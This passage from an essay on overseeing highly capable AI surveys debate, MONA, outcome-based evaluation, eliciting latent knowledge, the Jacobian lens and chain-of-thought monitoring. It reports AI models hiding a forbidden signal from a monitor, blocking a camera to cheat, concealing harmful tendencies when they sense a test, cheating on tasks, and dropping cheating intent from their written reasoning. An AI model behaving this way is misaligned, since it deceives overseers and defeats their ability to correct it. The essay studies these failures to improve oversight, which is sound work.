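The two small differences could easily be chance. In the other three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the pairs that showed no benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the objections without testing them. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because there were only five pairs. Further rounds of argument after the critic's opening statement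 made no measurable difference.

The critic was useful because it could point to concrete evidence, such as an input that made the program fail. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, but it could check whether a proposed rule matched an example. A critic of a strongly uncontainable plan may have no evidence that simple to point to.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model, not just to judge its answers. The model was trained on competition-style maths problems. A weaker judge voted eight times on each answer, and the model's reward was the share of votes it received. Without a critic, it learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic trained to argue against each solution, accuracy reached 74.7%, against a peak of 72.6% without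 one, and held up for much longer. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%.

In early trials, the critic learned to write at great length and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting it to 150 words, but a short limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle flaw. The judge could solve 66.7% of the problems alone, so the gap between judge and model was far smaller than the one between the householder and his visitor.

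*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest experiments with human judges. The five experiments had 507 participants and covered ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single AI adviser, assigned either the true or the false statement, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

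After a debate, people were still wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Their accuracy before the debate was below 50%, so switching to random guessing would have produced more than half of the improvement. Combining several people's votes in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could have been due to chance.

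Debate may not be the best format for a very weak judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI systems instead worked through their disagreement step by step until they agreed. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but made stronger judges' results about 3% worse. It also offers less protection than debate, since two systems that share a flaw may agree on the wrong answer.

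### Approving only what the overseer can foresee

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), proposed by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), is meant to stop a system from learning strategies its overseers don't understand, whereas debate is meant to help overseers understand more strategies.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose the action that leads to the largest expected total reward, now and later:

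r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the present step, r₂ the reward for the next one, and so on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A system trained this way may take a step that looks pointless if it leads to a high reward later. MONA replaces all the later rewards with the overseer's approval, A₁:

r₁ + A₁.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help in future, made without seeing the action's results. The system can still learn to carry out long plans, but only by taking steps that look useful to the overseer.

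Suppose a system has three days to cool the householder's rooms. On the first day it can buy either pipes for an air conditioner or spades to divert the stream. Neither purchase earns anything in itself. On the third day, the air conditioner would earn a reward of 10 and the diverted stream would earn 6. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, ordinary training values the pipes at 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 and the spades at about 4.9, so the system learns to buy pipes. With MONA, the householder rates the spades at 5 and the pipes at 0.5, because he can't see what the pipes are for, so the system learns to buy spades.

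Now suppose the pipes are for flooding the cellar where the thermometer hangs, so that it reads cold while the rooms stay hot. The numbers are the same, so MONA again leads the system to buy spades. The training discourages the trick even if the householder never notices or imagines it.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three artificial settings:

- **Writing tests.** A model wrote tests for a program, and then wrote a program to pass them. An automated rater checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so easy that a bad program could pass. Its measured reward was higher than with MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests.
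- **Reviewing loans.** A model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers had made nationality predict the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor didn't catch it. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality.
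- **Pushing boxes.** A simple program earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, but a camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. When training took enough future steps into account, the program learned to block the camera and push in both boxes. With MONA, it pushed in one, as the designers wanted.

In another version of the loan experiment, approval depended on how well a fixed copy of the model did when it finished the task, and the hidden signals came back. To keep MONA's protection, the overseer has to rate a step by whether it looks like a good idea rather than by its results.

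MONA does not prevent harmful tricks that take only one step. In the programming task, for instance, the model could write a program that just lists the expected answers to the tests. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend making the steps small enough to evaluate. That is difficult if the system is strongly uncontainable, because a short message or a few lines of code could do something its overseers wouldn't expect even after reading it. The system still has a reason to make each step look better than it is. MONA also removes only one incentive for long deceptive plans, so a system that learned to make them some other way could continue to do so.

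### The strategies MONA gives up

Approval in MONA depends on the overseer's estimate P_O(G | s). This estimate is low for a strongly uncontainable strategy, so MONA discourages good strategies of this kind as well as bad ones.

Farquhar and colleagues think a system trained with MONA would find it difficult, if not impossible, to learn a move like "Move 37", which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought it was a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. A system trained with MONA would have had the same problem learning to design the gravitational-wave detector if its overseer had been Adhikari, who would have called the design ridiculous.

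An overseer can come to recognise some of these strategies as workable by learning more before rating a step. The system could explain the step first, which would raise the estimate to P_O(G | s, K) if the explanation supplied the right background facts, but this would also give the system a chance to persuade the overseer of something false. A team of researchers could investigate the step, or people could bet on how useful it would be. Developers can also let training count rewards a few steps ahead. In the box experiment, this made the program more capable but also more likely to cheat.

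Whether MONA is worth using depends on the task. In Go the rules define winning exactly, so a baffling move that wins is a good move, and MONA would only hold the system back. When the reward is an imperfect measure of what people want, a baffling strategy with a high score may be a discovery or a trick. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for systems whose tricks people can't reliably detect. They don't recommend it for current systems, whose tricks they think developers can usually detect and correct. Even when tricks are hard to detect, developers might be reluctant to adopt MONA, because a competitor who trained in the ordinary way could get higher scores.

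### Judging by results

An overseer can also ignore the reasons for a plan and measure what it does. Thompson selected his evolved circuit this way, keeping whichever candidates best distinguished the two tones. The method doesn't limit how strange a strategy can be, so it is attractive for the strategies that MONA gives up.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used it to supervise AI systems doing alignment research. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and making claims that a source doesn't support. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to train it out of a small model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. It then kept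 trying for up to 48 hours.

The score combined three to five tests of the same behaviour. For each test, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

Chen and colleagues scored a method on each test by the share of the possible improvement it achieved, so raising a model from 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1 scored 0.5. They combined these scores using a geometric mean. A method that scores 0.9 on two tests but 0 on a third therefore scores 0 overall, although its ordinary average would be 0.6. This stops an agent from succeeding by improving only on the easy tests. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's performance in maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

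The agents improved the scores for all ten behaviours. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, on models up to 4.7 times larger and, mostly, in conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers also paid 28 people with AI safety experience to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal for all seven behaviours that people worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts.

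The researchers then had a weaker system try to correct a stronger one, which is closer to the situation that worries overseers. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% in an audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

These methods don't seem to have been strongly uncontainable. Each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method before seeing the result, and the methods mostly built on published research. For the problem of models giving in to users' beliefs, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own better answers, which extends an approach from 2023. The study shows that overseers can select useful methods by their scores, but people could probably have understood most of these methods.

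### What the scores miss

A score covers only what happens during the test. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. They also note that some failures may appear only when a system works on its own for days, and measuring those takes many long trials. A 48-hour experiment would not detect a plan's harm if that harm took ten years to appear.

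Rare failures are also easy to miss. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). Over ten million conversations, the model would do it about 1,000 times. Other failures have no test because nobody has thought of them. With a strongly uncontainable system, people might not recognise the danger even in a complete description of what the system did.

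Systems can also learn to score well without improving. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score, and none of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. They warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Judging systems by results also restores the incentive that MONA removes. In the loan experiment, rewarding good outcomes led the model to hide nationality in its summaries.

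Irreversible plans are the hardest to judge by their results. If an AI system proposed releasing an engineered microbe into the sea, its overseers could test the microbe in a tank, but it might behave differently in the sea. They would find out only after they could no longer undo the release. Results are most useful for plans that people can try on a small scale, watch for long enough and undo.

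### Will supervision keep pace?

Some researchers are cautiously optimistic. Kenton and colleagues find their results encouraging for debate, and think it is more likely than the alternatives to work as models improve, because the critic improves along with the system it criticises. Carro and colleagues call debate a viable path for human oversight, although they doubt that weaker AI judges can replace people. Chen and colleagues think that automating research on well-understood alignment failures may soon be practical.

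Others expect supervision to fail on the hardest tasks. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could go wrong even if alignment is solvable and no AI system sabotages the work. Much of this research involves vague questions on which human judgment is unreliable, so AI systems could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then release a dangerous system believing it was safe. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to this kind of work. Farquhar and his colleagues expect AI systems eventually to outgrow people's ability to detect their failures and anticipate their plans.

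Some of these researchers have contributed to both the optimistic and the pessimistic work. Irving helped invent debate and is an author of both the prover-estimator protocol and the pessimistic paper on automated research. Christiano, another of debate's inventors, helped discover obfuscated arguments, and he and Barnes believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small or robust enough for debate to verify.

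Supervising such systems depends heavily on whether critics improve faster than the work they criticise. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger models became better critics but also produced work that was harder to criticise. They also describe experiments with four games, including debate, in which the overseer's chance of success always fell as the system being overseen grew stronger. That suggests supervision will succeed less often unless overseers improve too.

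None of the experiments with weaker judges used strategies that well-informed people would have rejected when first shown them. Researchers could start with the gravitational-wave detectors, mixing the strange designs that work in simulation with equally strange ones that don't. Two AI systems would then debate each design before physicists who hadn't seen the simulations. If the physicists could learn to tell which designs work, that would be much stronger evidence that debate can help with strongly uncontainable strategies.

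## Reading a system's internal reasoning

Debate, MONA and test scores are all ways of judging an AI system from outside, by what it proposes, argues or achieves. If the householder could read the visitor's mind, he might not need any of them. Interpretability researchers try to do something similar with AI systems by working out what the numbers inside a network represent.

### Aims, facts and reasoning

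When a system proposes a plan, an overseer might want to read the system's aim, the background facts it relies on, and the reasoning that leads from those facts to the plan.

Knowing a plan's aim can be enough to reject it. If the householder finds out that the visitor wants to poison his family, he can send the visitor away without learning how the cabinet works. A good aim is less informative, because a visitor who wants to cool the rooms may still install pipes that leak.

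The background facts can make the plan understandable. If the householder reads in the visitor's mind that liquids boil at lower temperatures when the pressure drops, he has gained part of K, and he can check it with a pump. If he had all of K, he could see why the cabinet works, and the visitor would no longer be strongly uncontainable to him in matters of cooling.

Sometimes people lack only the reasoning, as Berliner and Day did in their chess ending. Reading the machine's whole calculation would not have helped them, because it was too long to follow.

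Reading a system's internal reasoning doesn't work if the concepts in it have no human equivalent. An overseer who learns that a system is trying to increase a certain pattern of 16,384 numbers can't tell whether the pattern represents cool rooms or dead householders.

Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) describes microscope AI, a suggestion from Olah, a founder of modern interpretability research. Developers would train a network to predict data, study what it had learned, and leave people to decide how to use that knowledge. For example, instead of asking Google Translate for translations, people would study what it has learned about languages. An overseer could then learn K without judging a plan that depends on it.

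Olah himself thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with systems that act. In a comment on Hubinger's article, Daniel Filan pointed out that Go players had learned a lot from watching strong programs play but, as far as he knew, nothing from looking inside them. The later experiment in which grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's concepts is a modest success for the idea.

### The guarded diamond

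An overseer could also settle for a truthful answer to a simple question. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted video, and the system searches for actions that lead to a video they will like. The actions may be far too complicated for anyone to follow.

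Some of those actions would leave the video showing a diamond after the real one was gone. The system might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. But if the predictor can foresee that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, something inside it presumably represents the tampering. The problem of getting a system to report such information honestly is called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

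Christiano and colleagues consider adding a *reporter*, a second part that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without finding out how the trick works. The answer gives them information about the outcome G but none about K, so they have to trust the answer.

To train the reporter, people label cases where they are sure what happened. Two different kinds of reporter would answer all of these cases correctly. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms and answers from that. A *human simulator* answers with what it predicts a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

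| What happens to the diamond | What people believe | Direct translator: "Is it there?" | Human simulator: "Is it there?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays on the pedestal | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief takes it after tampering that nobody can detect | It is there | No | Yes |

The reporters differ only in the last row, and people can't label that case correctly because they don't know the diamond has gone. More labels from the other rows wouldn't help. Labelling mistakes make the problem worse, because training then rewards the human simulator for matching the wrong label and penalises the direct translator for contradicting it.

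### Trying to separate the two reporters

One proposal is to let a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera software. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulated this observer would be penalised because its answer would contradict the operator's label.

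But training could instead produce a reporter that simulates a more careful observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter would perform perfectly until the system used a weakness that nobody could have thought of, such as one that depends on an unknown fact about transistors. The proposal therefore deals with tricks that the observer failed to consider, but not with strongly uncontainable ones.

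People could use AI assistants to learn more science, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that human science would always keep up with what a predictor learns. Training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The vault's predictor could then contain knowledge that nobody has the resources to turn into science.

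Another idea is to favour simple reporters, since a direct translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours, whereas a human simulator needs a model of how people think. But the dictionary could be so long that simulating a person would be simpler. If the predictor represented the world as atoms, for example, the entry for "how many people are in the room" would be enormous.

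Developers could also compare the reporter's answers across similar situations. Suppose the same tampering is obvious in one video and invisible in a nearly identical one. A reporter that mentions the tampering only in the first case is probably describing what people would notice.

Christiano and colleagues discard a method once they can describe any plausible case in which it fails. A method that doesn't meet this very strict standard might still work on real systems. They hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. The problem still appears to be open in its strict form, but researchers have made some progress on easier versions.

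In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues found that they could sometimes read a language model's yes-or-no answers from its activations without labels. They looked for a pattern that assigned opposite answers to a statement and its negation. The next year, some of the researchers who later proposed MONA added a character's opinion to the text and found that the method often picked up that opinion instead of the truth, which is the same kind of error a human simulator makes.

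Alex Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained language models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. A probe, which is a simple readout of a model's internal activations, could usually still recover the right answer from the middle layers, often even on harder questions than those used to train the probe. So a model can state something false while its activations contain the truth in a form that a probe can read. But the researchers could tell that the probe worked because they knew the right answers. Nobody could check a probe this way on tampering that people can't detect.

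### Do more capable systems become harder to read?

A direct translator would be easier to build if the system's concepts were close to ours. According to Hubinger, Olah expects models to become easier to interpret and then harder as they become more capable.

Very simple models are easy to read. For example, a formula that predicts house prices from floor area has one number for the value of each extra square metre. Larger models are harder to read. Olah thinks this is because they don't have room for the concepts they need, so they rely on confused approximations. He found that still better models had clearer concepts. InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, was easier to interpret than AlexNet, from 2012. He conjectured that this improvement would continue up to about human ability, and that models beyond that point would still have crisp concepts, but increasingly alien ones.

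If Olah is right, interpretability will work best on systems about as capable as people and get worse as strongly uncontainable strategies become more likely. He expected the decline to be gradual. Commenting on Hubinger's account of his views, he called it pretty accurate and predicted "abstractions that are extremely useful if you can internalize them", but that take more and more effort to understand. Studying vision networks had already taught him more about distinguishing dog breeds than he ever needed to know. Hubinger thought the decline might disappear if AI systems helped the overseers, though that would bring back the problems with debate.

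Filan found the evidence for the conjecture weak. A network's concepts may look human without anyone knowing how the network constructs them. When researchers search freely for images that strongly activate one part of a network, they often get bizarre, unrecognisable ones. He also argued that easy concepts can be hard to find. Everybody is familiar with the concept of a chair, but a neuroscientist can't recover the details of your concept from the wiring of your brain.

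Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel tested the rising part of the curve in 2023. They showed people images that strongly or weakly activated one unit of a network, and asked which of two new images would activate it more. Across nine networks, people did no better with larger networks or with ones trained on more data. None of the modern networks was easier to interpret than Olah's example, InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). These results count against a general rise, but the experiment covered only single units in vision networks, and a network can spread a clear concept over many units.

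The evidence that a system's concepts become harder for people to understand as it surpasses human ability comes mainly from games, and it is mixed. Grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's concepts, but those concepts had been chosen for being teachable. A better test would apply the same tools to a family of models ranging from weak to superhuman at one task, and measure how long people needed to learn the concepts at each level.

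### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines become superhuman, because those machines can do things people don't yet know how to do. They propose making up new words for the machines' concepts.

They think familiar words can mislead researchers. In 2017, OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". The name suggests that the network has our concept of sentiment. A new word would remind people that the network's version probably differs from ours in ways they haven't discovered.

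Hewitt and colleagues added new words to a language model's vocabulary. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, and they trained only the numbers for the new words. One word stood for a human requirement about answer length, and another for a human notion of variety. Putting these words in a prompt changed the model's answers as intended. A third word stood for the model's own notion of a good answer, and using it in prompts helped show what kinds of answers the model rated highly.

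You can combine such a word with ordinary ones, for instance by asking for a short poem that is good in the machine's sense, and see what changes. People learn words from each other in a similar way. But people already understand length and variety, so only the word for the machine's notion of quality tests whether they can learn something from the model.

Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that people can have a name for a concept without understanding it. They borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people can learn things slightly too hard to learn alone if somebody helps them. If the visitor taught the householder the word "pressure", they could both use it to refer to the same thing, but the householder would still need his afternoon with the pump to understand it.

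Hewitt and colleagues argue that people need new words for machine concepts, even if existing words could describe them at length. Without the word "house", you couldn't communicate well, because you would have to describe a house every time you mentioned one, and you couldn't form words like "houseboat". New words could also help with strategies whose reasons are too long to follow. An explanation that takes a thousand steps in old terms may take ten once people have learned the right concept. There is no guarantee that every long explanation can be shortened this way, and the longest chess endings give little reason to expect it.

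A complete map of the network wouldn't require choosing any words, but it might not be enough to understand the network. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a small worm, *C. elegans*, and Hewitt and colleagues note that this hasn't been enough to understand the worm.

### Thoughts that a model could put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model's internal activity that correspond to words the model already has. They worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude models.

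Let h be the list of activations in one layer of the model. The researchers calculated how a tiny change in h would affect the model's final layer, and so its chances of saying each word, now or later in the text. The effect depends on the text, so they averaged it over 1,000 prompts. For layer ℓ, this gives a table of numbers

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ.

The researchers multiply the current activations by J_ℓ, then apply the model's usual method for turning its final layer into words. This gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those the activations most incline the model to say at some point, even if it never says them. Mathematicians call a table like J_ℓ a Jacobian, so the researchers call their method the Jacobian lens.

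In one example, the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component of the activations with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers.

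The researchers made similar swaps in 50 questions that needed an unstated middle step. They produced the intended new answer in 70% of trials with the two larger models and 54% with the smallest. Changing the words changes the model's conclusions, so the words are more than labels that researchers have attached to the activity.

The lens could also reveal a model's aims. In a model trained to exploit the biases of the system that scored its answers, it showed "reward" and "bias". In one trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". An overseer who saw those words could refuse the code without finding the flaw in it. However, the researchers knew what to look for, and an overseer would have to notice the revealing words among many ordinary ones.

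Some readouts during safety tests included "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised that it was being tested. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the representations behind these words, the model sometimes showed harmful tendencies that it had otherwise concealed and that a test of its behaviour alone would have missed.

### What the words leave out

The sayable part of the activations never accounts for more than 10% of their variation, but some tasks depend heavily on it. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of each unstated middle step into a sayable part and a remainder. Swapping the sayable part changed the model's answer as intended in 61% of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%. The remainder had its effect mostly by changing the sayable part in later layers. When the researchers blocked those changes, the success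 rate of swapping the remainder fell to 6%.

This is encouraging for overseers, because if a system has to combine several steps silently to form a plan, some of those steps may show up as words. But the middle steps in these questions were things like spiders and countries, which have ordinary names. We can't tell from these results whether reasoning with a concept that has no name would also pass through words.

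Other processing makes little use of the part the model can put into words. The researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and replaced the "Spanish" component with "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model could also break lines at the right width, which requires tracking their length, yet numbers appeared in the lens only when a question required it to report or use the count.

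A system could therefore have a skill that leaves no trace in words. If it had learned which phrases make a particular operator compliant, as these models learned where to break a line, the lens might show that its goal was to get the door opened, but not why its message would work. That would give the operator enough reason to refuse the request, but they still wouldn't understand the strategy.

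The lens is also limited to single units of the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" (hidden instructions planted in a text) appears as two separate words. It doesn't show how concepts relate either, so an overseer who read "gas", "family" and "harm" couldn't tell whether the system planned to harm the family with gas or protect them from it. The lens is therefore better at showing aims and facts than the reasoning that connects them.

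Some readouts made no sense to the researchers. They don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a one-word name, or real content they failed to recognise. This is the most important gap for strongly uncontainable strategies. A householder using the lens on the visitor might see "lid", "squeeze" and "weight" when the visitor was thinking of pressure, and dismiss the words as nonsense.

Most of the evidence comes from one company's models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* tries to reproduce a small example on an open model. Gurnee and colleagues consider the lens an imperfect tool that captures only part of the structure they are looking for.

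### Training on what the tools show

Developers could reward models for good thoughts and penalise bad ones. Olah saw some promise in giving feedback on how a model reaches its answers, as teachers do when they ask pupils to show their working, but he and his co-authors warned that a model might learn to fool the people using tools to read its reasoning. Yudkowsky similarly argues, in item 27 of his list on MIRI's website, that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

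Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to give honest, ethical reflections if someone interrupted its work and asked for them. Nobody interrupted it in the tests, but the training still lowered its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1, when it had to report on work in which an AI agent had fabricated a software bug. Removing words related to those reflections from the model's activations raised the score to 0.22, so most of the improvement depended on them.

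This is a promising way to make models more honest, but it also shows that training can put reassuring words into the activity that overseers read. Here the words came with better behaviour, but a system might instead learn to keep "honest" active while a process outside the part that can be put into words did something else. Developers would be wise to keep some of their tools out of training as an independent check.

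Yudkowsky says in item 26 that even if overseers could reliably detect that a moderately powerful system was planning to kill people, they wouldn't learn from this how to build a more powerful system that wasn't. They would have a reason to stop, but a competitor may carry on.

### Reasoning in plain text

Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and people can read this text without special tools. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Tomek Korbak and colleagues from several rival AI companies and research groups argued that developers should monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. A model can do only a limited amount of work between one word and the next, so for hard enough tasks it has to use the text as working memory. Models also tend to think aloud when they don't need to, which may reveal their intentions.

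Experiments with the Jacobian lens offer some support for the idea that models use text as working memory. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the representations that models can put into words, the models did much better on maths problems if they could write out the steps than if they had to answer directly. They seemed to store in the text what they would otherwise have had to hold internally.

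However, a model's written reasoning is not always a faithful account of how it reached its answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers slipped hints into questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 only 39%. Using a hint takes little work, so the models may not have needed to write about it. Google DeepMind researchers found that models had much more trouble hiding their intentions when a task was hard enough to require written reasoning. Most strategies that worry overseers would probably be that hard, but a system that got better at silent reasoning could work out more of them without writing anything down.

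A model's written reasoning can also be hard to read. Arun Jose studied 14 reasoning models in 2025 and found that many of them drifted into illegible text before giving a clear answer. Developers had trained these models to reach correct answers, and this training does not reward readable reasoning. When Jose made a model rely only on the legible parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by about half, so at least some of the illegible text helped it reach correct answers.

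Penalising a model for revealing bad intentions in its reasoning is also risky, because it may learn to leave them out. OpenAI researchers trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when its chain of thought revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped mentioning it in its chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues warned that models' reasoning might not stay readable, because of this kind of training and because future models may reason in lists of numbers instead of words.

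A readable chain of thought is most useful for catching bad aims, which can usually be stated in everyday words. If the visitor had written down his plan to gas the family in their sleep, the householder could have read it and thrown him out. Notes from an honest visitor would have helped the householder less. He could have read that the pressure falls when the liquid passes through the narrow opening, but he would not have understood what that was meant to achieve.
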